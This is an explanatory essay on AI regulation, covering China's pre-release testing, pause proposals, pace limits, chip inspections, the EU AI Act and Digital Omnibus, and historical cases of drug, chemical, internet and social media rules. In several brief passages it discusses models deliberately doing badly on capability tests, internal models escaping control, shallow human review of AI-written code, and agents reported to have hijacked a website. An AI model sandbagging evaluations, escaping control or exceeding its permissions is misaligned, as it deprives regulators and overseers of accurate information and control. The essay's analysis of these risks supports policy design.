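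The two refusal rates limit both missed refusals and unnecessary ones. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first test and fail the second. However, the developer carries much of the burden of proof and runs the tests itself or hires someone to run them. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put their own questions to models, and that one company needed months and a second attempt to pass.

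Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them during that year. A government can therefore run a pre-release system for hundreds of services, though these figures don't count the products that companies abandoned or weakened because of it.

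Much of the system is a form of censorship. The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the tests cover political content as well as discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. A model that gave useful instructions for making a pathogen in response to 2% of the test questions could still pass.

The measures do not cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the Chinese public. China's system is therefore a useful example of how to administer licensing, but a poor guide to preventing accidents inside a laboratory.

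### What happened to the calls for a pause

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a public and verifiable six-month pause, which laboratories and independent experts would use to agree on safety protocols.

No major developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but that was the company's own schedule, not an agreement with its rivals. In May Google said that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

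A limit set at GPT-4's level would also have been hard to enforce. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders had no figure to compare with a rival's training run. Nobody could be sure that a model was more powerful than GPT-4 until its developer had trained it.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support, but it did not name a body to decide when those conditions had been met. Like the pause letter, it did not lead the major developers to stop.

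In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Unlike the ban in the 2025 statement, this one would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban avoids disputes about when to lift it, but Congress would have to pass another law to allow superintelligence if researchers later found a safe way to build it.

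On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills that include a narrower, temporary measure, a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Such a rule has to define self-improvement carefully. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code, so a broad definition would stop ordinary work, while a narrow one could let a company automate nearly all of the work as long as it kept one person in charge.

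### Measuring a limit on pace

The SAFE draft is the first federal bill to address the pace of AI development directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The centre could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

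Capabilities are the most relevant thing to limit, but they are hard to measure precisely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A regulator could try to lengthen the doubling time to 14 months.

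Over seven months, this rule would allow the length to grow by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. METR's estimates for individual models in that study were uncertain by a factor of roughly two, so the regulator could not reliably tell whether a company had complied. Over 28 months, the rule would allow growth by a factor of 4 instead of 16. A violation would then be much easier to prove, but the company would have had a dangerous model for a long time. A company could also make its model do badly on the tests.

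Inputs are easier to measure, because an inspector can check how many chips a data centre contains and how much electricity it uses. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips for evidence of training runs the developer had not declared.

If a secret run uses a share f of the chips and inspectors examine k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one used in the run is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. Checking 30 chips gives a 96% chance of detecting a run that uses 10% of them, but only a 26% chance if the run uses 1%. Inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to raise that 26% to 95%. This works only if they know where all the chips are and can trust the saved copies. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have helped inspectors locate the chips by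 creating an AI Safety Review Office to oversee advanced chips, rented computing power and frontier models.

A limit on computing power would still allow capabilities to grow as algorithms improved. A regulator enforcing it would also learn little about automated research, because an AI agent that designs an experiment for its developer can use the same chips, in much the same way, as one that writes software for a customer. The regulator would need the developer's internal records, such as those showing who proposed and approved each experiment and how much of the resulting code a person checked.

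Even detailed records can hide poor oversight. An engineer who approves 400 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. A company could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every change, even if nobody understood most of them. Inspectors could choose some changes at random and ask the engineers to explain them.

Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, the testing centre would track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This tracking would not slow developers down, but it could provide a baseline for a later limit on the pace of development.

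### Enforcement, secret use and rivals abroad

Critics of strict rules doubt that a government could enforce them against companies with far more money and technical staff. Fines alone would often be too small. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it could afford a penalty of $1 million a day to keep a profitable model on sale. A government could instead suspend the model, since customers would quickly notice if it was still available. The government would need enough staff to know when to suspend a model. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for establishing its regulator in one line of the definitions while requiring it to write rules for developers, license the verification organisations and process their reports.

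Secret internal use is harder to detect. If a law requires approval only for public release, a developer can keep its strongest model inside the company and use it for research. Strict release rules could make this more attractive. The model could still escape or help build a more dangerous successor. Governments cannot rely on companies to report such incidents voluntarily. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website but kept the incident quiet.

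The SAFE draft requires tests before internal use and places government evaluators inside the company. A developer could still try to hide a model from them, but it would also have to conceal the computing power and trust every employee involved to keep quiet. The evaluators might also become too friendly with the staff they see every day. The government could rotate them between companies, though each would then need time to learn how a new laboratory works.

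The objection about foreign rivals is weaker against a licence for public release. Such a licence could also cover foreign services, as China's filing system does in its own market, and would not necessarily slow American research. The objection applies in full to a pace limit or moratorium.

China's pre-release system weakens the claim that its companies face no restrictions, but it does not resolve the objection to a pause, because it does not restrict their internal development. One possible reply is for each country to pass a law limiting the pace of development and prepare its inspectors, but apply the limit only while the other country accepts equivalent inspections. This would avoid a long one-sided delay, but a rival could still gain some months before inspectors discovered a secret project. Each government would have to decide in advance how large a secret project it could tolerate,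 since that determines how many chips inspectors must check.

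## How early rules are kept correctable, and how the EU AI Act has aged

A legislature that regulates AI early will get some details wrong, whether it requires incident reports or limits the pace of development. Collingridge therefore preferred decisions that people can correct easily. Lawmakers can make a statute easier to correct by giving it an expiry date, scheduling reviews, leaving technical details to other bodies, supervising trials of new products, or applying a duty only when a model shows a particular ability. The European Union's AI Act uses most of these methods, and the EU has already had to amend it.

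### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. If the rule becomes outdated, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to repeal it.

A law may expire before there is enough evidence to judge it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. A study funded by the Justice Department concluded in 2004 that it was too early to assess the ban's effect on gun crime, but the ban lapsed that September. A legislature can also remove the expiry date, as Congress did in 2006 for 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that had one.

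Companies may put off complying with a rule that could soon disappear. For example, a developer has little reason to buy a monitoring system that will last ten years if the duty to use it may end in three.

Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance. Suppose a rule saves 10 million people €3 a year each and costs five companies €4 million a year each. The rule is worth keeping because it saves €30 million a year and costs €20 million. But each company has a strong reason to fight it, while a person who saves €3 has little reason to defend it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves industry for this reason. Carvão and colleagues note that this need not involve corruption, since companies also gain influence through their expertise and through staff who move between industry and government.

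A scheduled review is less drastic, because the rule stays in force during the review. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. It also requires broader evaluations from August 2028. But a review can be late, or nobody may act on it. For instance, the Commission can propose a new ban, but only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can enact it.

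### Details that other bodies fill in later

A statute can set a threshold and let a regulator change it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas California's agency cannot amend the threshold in its state's law. The Commission's change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six.

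The Commission's power has a weak kind of sunset clause. It lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, although either can revoke it at any time. These conditions appear in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

A regulator that can lower a threshold can also raise it under pressure from industry. Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to plan. A developer might start a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, and learn halfway through that the threshold has fallen to 5 × 10^24. A notice period would solve this but would leave the old threshold in force for longer.

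Technical standards let lawmakers state an aim, such as accuracy, while engineers work out how to measure it. This keeps numbers that would quickly go out of date out of the statute. But companies may face a legal duty before anyone has written the standard that explains how to meet it. Large companies also have more influence over the standards, because they can afford to send engineers to years of meetings.

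Regulatory sandboxes let officials see how rules work on a real product before it goes on sale. A bank might test credit-scoring software on 5,000 applicants while its staff check every refusal. Eguiluz and colleagues explain that authorities can stop such a test if serious risks appear, and that companies avoid fines if they follow the agreed plan. But a small trial may miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a product. The companies that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest, and officials who helped develop a product may be reluctant to criticise it.

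### Duties that depend on a measured ability

A law can be written so that stronger safeguards apply only once testing shows that a model has a particular dangerous ability. This avoids using computation as a proxy for danger. The US executive order of June 2026 uses this kind of trigger, although the steps that follow are voluntary.

The trigger for safeguards has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete half the steps in a test of laboratory work. Scores rise by three percentage points a month, developers run the test every four months, and a result may be five points too low. A model could gain 12 points before the next test, so the safeguards must start at a score of 50 − 12 − 5 = 33%. With monthly tests, they could start at 42% and would apply to fewer harmless models.

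This calculation fails if abilities jump suddenly or if a model deliberately does badly on the test. A developer that expects costly duties if it finds the ability also has a reason not to look hard for it. Outside testers would reduce that problem, but only if they had enough access to the model.

### The structure of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks.

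| Category | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring; most live facial recognition by police in public places | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit, border control, safety parts in medical devices | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Uses with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content |
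| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |

The act sets no special requirements for most other software, such as spam filters and video games. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

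The high-risk rules are proactive because a company must meet them before it sells a system, but they are weaker than a licensing requirement because most companies can assess their own systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned use, whichever is higher, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations.

### What the 2021 proposal did not foresee

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the act divided AI into unacceptable, high and limited risks. The Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The original approach worked for a tool that ranks job applicants, because the tool's purpose determines its risk. But the same language model can rank applicants, write a poem or help somebody attack a computer network, and its developer may not know which of these customers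 will use it for.

EU governments had noticed part of the problem before ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates their negotiating position to 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released the chatbot. The position already covered general-purpose systems, but it left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to them.

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed direct duties for developers of the underlying models. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The Parliament and the Council agreed on binding rules in December, after three days of talks.

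The agreement on the AI Act included a threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered the most advanced models available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold therefore marked the frontier of the market in 2023, and nobody had found that models became dangerous at that level. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it.

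Lawmakers treated the threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks because of its capabilities. This form of capability-triggered duty lets the EU deal with an unusually efficient model without changing the threshold.

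### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were to follow in August 2026, but they depended on technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

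The timetable was very optimistic. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the final act, so the engineers started from a draft law that lawmakers were still changing. After publication, they had nine months until the first deadline. The standards bodies also work by consensus, which is slow when the subject includes fundamental rights as well as engineering.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they were not. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission's approach would have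 given companies time to use the standards, but they could not have known the starting date in advance. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the standards may not be ready by then.

The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July and changed the timetable as follows:

| Rules | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
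|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
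| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus became law only six days before the original August deadline. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had failed to reach an agreement expected in April because they disagreed over regulated products. For eight months, companies had to decide whether to spend money preparing for a deadline that would probably change.

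The delay could also exempt some systems permanently. A hiring tool for private employers that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. Vendors therefore have 16 more months to launch exempt products, and a reason to avoid significant design changes afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

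Other amendments reduced the burden on companies. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts unless a malfunction would endanger people. It also replaced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty from companies altogether.

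### Enforcement and costs

Most of the act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and their enforcement began the same day, according to the Council of the EU. The Commission also gained the power that day to fine developers of general-purpose models, a year after those developers' duties began. By December it had held that power for only four months, and the high-risk rules were still a year from taking effect. Any fines issued so far would therefore be weak evidence of how well the act works.

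The Omnibus strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office can inspect premises in the EU, order a company to give it access to a system, and charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply. For a company with €30 billion in annual turnover, the limit is about €4.1 million a day.

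The published compliance costs are forecasts, because nobody can measure the full cost until companies have to comply. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimated a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, put the cost at about €29,300 a year per system.

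If the estimate Mills reports is about right, the burden depends heavily on company size. It would be negligible for a large bank, but a startup with one hiring tool and €300,000 in annual revenue would spend 8% to 13% of that revenue. The Omnibus addresses this partly by letting more small and medium-sized companies use simpler documents, but leaves most of the underlying requirements in place.

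### Whether the act missed its target or adapted

The high-risk rules are good evidence that an early law can miss its target. They were the centre of the 2021 proposal, yet they will start more than six and a half years after it. In the meantime, lawmakers had to add a chapter for the models that became the most important part of the industry. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes in the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. The delay does not resolve her complaint that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a job applicant might complain that protection will arrive 16 months late.

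The rules for general-purpose AI support the opposite conclusion. Although lawmakers added them late, they took effect more than two years before the high-risk rules will. One reason is that developers could use a voluntary code of practice instead of waiting for official standards. The Commission published the code in July 2025, less than a month before the duties began. A code gives companies less legal protection than a standard, but this one was ready on time. The delay to the high-risk rules may therefore be a stronger argument against relying on slow standards bodies than against early law.

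The timing was also lucky, because ChatGPT appeared while the act was still a draft and lawmakers could add a chapter without amending an existing law. If they had adopted the act in mid-2022, they would have needed a new proposal and another round of negotiations. The chapter is evidence that a slow legislature can respond to events, but not that an enacted law is easy to correct.

The bans on sexual deepfakes are a better test of that. They followed a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council added a ban to its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and the final version took effect less than nine months later. Lawmakers could move quickly because the act already had a list of banned uses, a system of fines and authorities to enforce them. They also had an unusual opportunity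 because the Omnibus had to pass before August for other reasons.

Yet the act's own correction mechanisms contributed little. The Commission must review the bans every year, but its proposal did not include this one. The Parliament and the Council added it through ordinary legislation. Having an early law made the reaction faster in this case, but the ban still came after people had been harmed.

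Whether a change counts as adaptation depends partly on what lawmakers had learned. If they had postponed the high-risk rules because hiring software turned out to discriminate less than they feared, they would have been correcting a mistake about the risk. The stated reason in the Omnibus is that standards and national authorities were not ready. The Council also presented it as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Neither reason concerns new evidence about harm to job applicants or patients.

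If the standards are ready and the high-risk rules start at the next deadline, in December 2027, the postponement will look like an expensive but temporary mistake. A second postponement for the same reason would be strong evidence that the EU legislated before it could carry out its own rules. The Omnibus also kept the compute threshold and the Commission's power to change it. The case for adaptable law would be stronger if the Commission acted on evidence that a smaller model was dangerous before that model caused an accident.

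Neither of these tests would show whether the act protects anyone. To find out in hiring, researchers could send matched applications to employers that use AI tools in the EU and in a country without such rules. Suppose the gap in rejection rates between two ethnic groups fell from 12 to 7 percentage points in the EU, and from 11 to 9 in the other country. The act might then account for three of the five points by which the EU gap narrowed. The researchers would have to separate new tools from exempt ones and start before December 2027 to have a baseline.

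## Fields regulated after the harm: medicines, chemicals and the internet

Nobody can yet measure whether the EU's AI Act protects people. Medicines, industrial chemicals and the internet have much longer histories, so we can compare what governments lost by waiting for harm with the burdens their rules later imposed.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 act

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had safely taken as tablets. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and in September it began shipping the product as Elixir Sulfanilamide.

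The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) notes that medical journals had already linked diethylene glycol to kidney damage and that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine. With the help of local officials, they recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons. Patients had drunk the rest. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had mislabelled it as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

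A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. After the deaths, legislators strengthened it to make companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. President Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938, nine months after the first shipments. The act let a company start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, which is similar to the stop powers in some recent AI bills.

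The cost of the new requirement is hard to measure, but companies continued to develop drugs. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the FDA approved an average of 46 new drugs a year before Congress tightened the law in 1962.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. Companies marketed it in 46 countries, and doctors recommended it for morning sickness. The drug caused birth defects, including missing or shortened arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies.

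Before thalidomide went on sale, a Grünenthal employee gave samples to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* The birth was a warning, though a single case could have had many causes. A company that tracked pregnant patients could have noticed a pattern within a year or two of the launch.

The paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961 by questioning the parents of malformed babies. About 20% of the mothers in his initial survey reported taking the drug. When he asked about it by name, half said they had taken it. He warned the manufacturer, Grünenthal, that November, four years after it launched the drug.

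The American company Richardson-Merrell had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer. She judged the safety data incomplete and asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy. Each time she found the application incomplete, the 60-day period started again. If she had let the period run out, the drug could have gone on sale a year before Lenz's warning.

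The official US count was 17 babies harmed by thalidomide, which is probably too low, and some of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad. But West Germany, with less than a third of the US population, had thousands of cases. The approval step in the 1938 act therefore prevented a disaster that its drafters had not foreseen, although it needed an official willing to resist pressure from the company.

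The act left a serious gap by allowing companies to distribute unapproved drugs for testing. Richardson-Merrell had supplied more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a drug bill before any of this became public. Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that few people in Congress listened to Kefauver. The bill's original aims included lower drug prices, according to *Orphans in the Market*. In July 1962 Kefauver told the press about thalidomide. Congress passed a revised bill that October, 11 months after Lenz's warning, with most of the price measures removed.

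Under the 1962 amendments, a company that wanted to sell a drug had to submit its plans for human trials, keep records of side effects, prove that the drug was effective and wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The rules on trials and approval addressed the weaknesses that thalidomide had exposed, but the effectiveness rule did not, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

### What the 1962 rules cost

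In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 amendments, compared with the 16 a year that appeared (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). He also found that ineffective drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before, which suggests that the missing drugs were not mostly useless ones. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

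Peltzman blamed the law for the entire fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that he predicted the number of new drugs from demand alone and ignored other possible causes. Chemists might already have found the easiest drugs, companies and doctors might have become more cautious after thalidomide, and scientific advances might have made safety tests more expensive.

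To separate these causes from the law, they compared the United States with the United Kingdom, which had sold thalidomide and had looser rules until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and a third in the United Kingdom. If causes shared by both countries explain the British fall, the American rules explain the remaining difference, a factor of about two.

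Their full statistical analysis gave a similar result. The amendments multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total rise in costs. Peltzman was therefore right that the rules were expensive, but he probably exaggerated their effect.

He also measured the cost of making an existing system stricter, since the market he used as his baseline already had the 1938 safety check. His estimate is therefore not an argument against approval in general.

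Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund quicker FDA reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved under this system and later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

A single drug could reverse that result. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of the cases in the lower estimate were fatal and each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 627,000 years of life, twice the highest estimate of the gains.

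Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures because they came from a model with many assumptions, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even without the fees. Still, one wrong decision about a product that millions of people use can outweigh the good a regulator does by being right about nearly every other product.

Mulligan argues that slow approval may also lead people to try unproven remedies that the FDA does not control while they wait for an approved treatment. If a country delayed its safest AI models for a year, some users might similarly choose foreign or published models with weaker safeguards.

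### Chemicals that were already on sale

The US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, after scientists found industrial chemicals in wildlife and food. These included PCBs, oily liquids used in electrical equipment, which had been making factory workers ill since the 1930s. The act banned PCBs but let companies keep selling most other existing chemicals without testing them.

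About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of them, according to *Chemical Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. To order tests, the EPA usually needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that large numbers of people were exposed to it, but for an obscure chemical, only the tests could provide that evidence.

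Banning a chemical was harder still. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898. In 1989 the EPA ordered companies to phase out most uses of asbestos, which it estimated would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. A federal appeals court overturned the rule in 1991, finding that the EPA lacked "substantial evidence". The agency had to prove that the risk was unreasonable and that no less burdensome measure would be enough. By 2009 the government had restricted only five existing chemicals under the act, GAO told Congress.

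Most of the harm from asbestos had already happened by 1989, when the EPA issued the ban that the court overturned. The EPA links asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, largely from exposure decades earlier, so an early ban would have saved far more lives than the 1989 ban would have.

The European Union reversed the burden of proof with its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. Before using a chemical on a list of the most worrying substances, a company generally has to show that it can control the risks, as GAO explains.

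Suppose nobody has tested a common solvent for its effects on health. Under the original TSCA, it would stay on the market until the EPA found enough evidence to act, whereas under REACH it would have to leave the market unless its makers supplied the required data. REACH phased in this requirement for existing chemicals, with the last deadline in 2018.

In 2003 the European Commission forecast that REACH would directly cost the chemical industry €2.3 billion over 11 years. REACH made companies responsible for providing evidence about their chemicals. The EU got far more data this way than the United States did, but officials later found that many of the companies' registrations were incomplete.

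The United States did not thoroughly revise its own law until June 2016, 40 years after passing it. The new act required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals, and asbestos was among the first ten, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. In 2024, the EPA banned the only kind of asbestos still in use. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that a legal challenge to the ban was still undecided in mid-2026.

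The 2016 act also required the EPA to decide on each new chemical before a company could produce it. These reviews should take 90 days but often take longer, and chemical companies that had supported the act now want Congress to change it, according to Manufacturing Dive. House Republicans drafted a bill in January 2026 that would speed up approvals and limit the concerns the EPA could raise (Bloomberg Law, *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law*, 2026). Like the dispute over the 1962 drug amendments, this one began once companies had to wait for a positive decision.

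### Security added to the internet afterwards

The internet grew out of a US Defense Department network whose small group of users mostly trusted each other. Its engineers designed protocols, the rules computers follow when they exchange data, with few checks on who had sent a message. For example, the 1982 email protocol let senders write any return address.

Researchers were already worried about computer security. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000. It warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily.

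In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He reportedly wanted to count the machines on the internet. The worm copied itself far more often than he intended, and he couldn't stop it. Within a day it had reached an estimated 5% to 10% of all connected computers.

Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and was sentenced to probation, a fine and community service. The Defense Department funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future attacks. Neither the conviction nor the new team required companies to sell safer software.

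Companies added security over the following decades, but new systems had to keep working with old ones. In the 2000s, engineers developed ways to verify where an email came from, but Google and Yahoo began requiring them from high-volume senders only in 2024. That year the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most products that connect to a network. Its main obligations take effect in December 2027, 51 years after the 1976 warning.

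Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that cyberattacks cost American consumers 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP a year. Early design decisions can explain only part of this cost, because many criminals trick people into giving away their passwords, which a better protocol would not prevent. The Morris worm exploited programming errors and weak passwords more than flaws in the internet's basic protocols.

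Strict early security rules might also have made the network too expensive for many universities, because encryption was slow on the computers of the 1970s. Governments sometimes made security worse. In the 1990s, US export rules led companies to sell weaker encryption abroad. In 2015, long after the government had relaxed those rules, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the weaker encryption.

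### Social media and Section 230

Social media had an early law, but it protected companies. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a website is generally not liable for what its users post.

Section 230 allowed small forums and review sites to grow without checking every post for libel. But it also blocked many of the lawsuits over harm that supporters of permissionless innovation rely on. This limit was in place eight years before Facebook existed.

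Apart from an early data-protection law for children under 13, few rules addressed children's safety. In 2019 Instagram's researchers found that the app made body-image problems worse for about a third of the teenage girls who had them. The public learned of this in 2021, when a former employee leaked the research. The United Kingdom passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and since December 2025 Australia has required major platforms to keep people under 16 from having accounts.

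Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms children's mental health, so the harm caused by the delay is uncertain. The new rules also have drawbacks, since adults may have to prove their age and isolated teenagers may lose contact with people who support them.

### What disasters do for regulation

| | Danger could have been known | What triggered the rule | Gap before the rule | Cost of delay | Cost of the rule |
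|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elixir Sulfanilamide** | Before sale in 1937 | Deaths within weeks | Nine months from the first shipments | More than 100 deaths | Unclear, but companies kept developing drugs |
| **Thalidomide** | By about 1959, by tracking pregnancies | Birth defects abroad | About three years | More than 10,000 affected babies worldwide | About double the cost of each new drug |
| **Asbestos (US)** | 1898 | Gradual evidence of disease | 126 years | Many thousands of deaths | $450–800 million for the 1989 rule, by the EPA's estimate |
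| **Internet security** | 1976 | Decades of attacks | 51 years in the EU | Part of the annual cost of cybercrime | Not yet known |
| **Social media and children** | 2019, inside the company | Leaked research and public concern | Four years in the UK | Disputed | Age checks and lost access |

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly trace new regulation to crises, tragedies or scandals. In both drug cases, a proposal already existed when the disaster happened. The deaths gave legislators public support and a specific product to regulate, which made it harder for opponents to delay the proposals.

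The speed of the response depended more on the harm's visibility than on its size. Asbestos killed far more Americans than the elixir, but its victims usually fell ill decades after they breathed the dust, so there was never one moment when Congress had to respond. AI that gradually made hiring less fair could likewise attract less attention than one dramatic accident.

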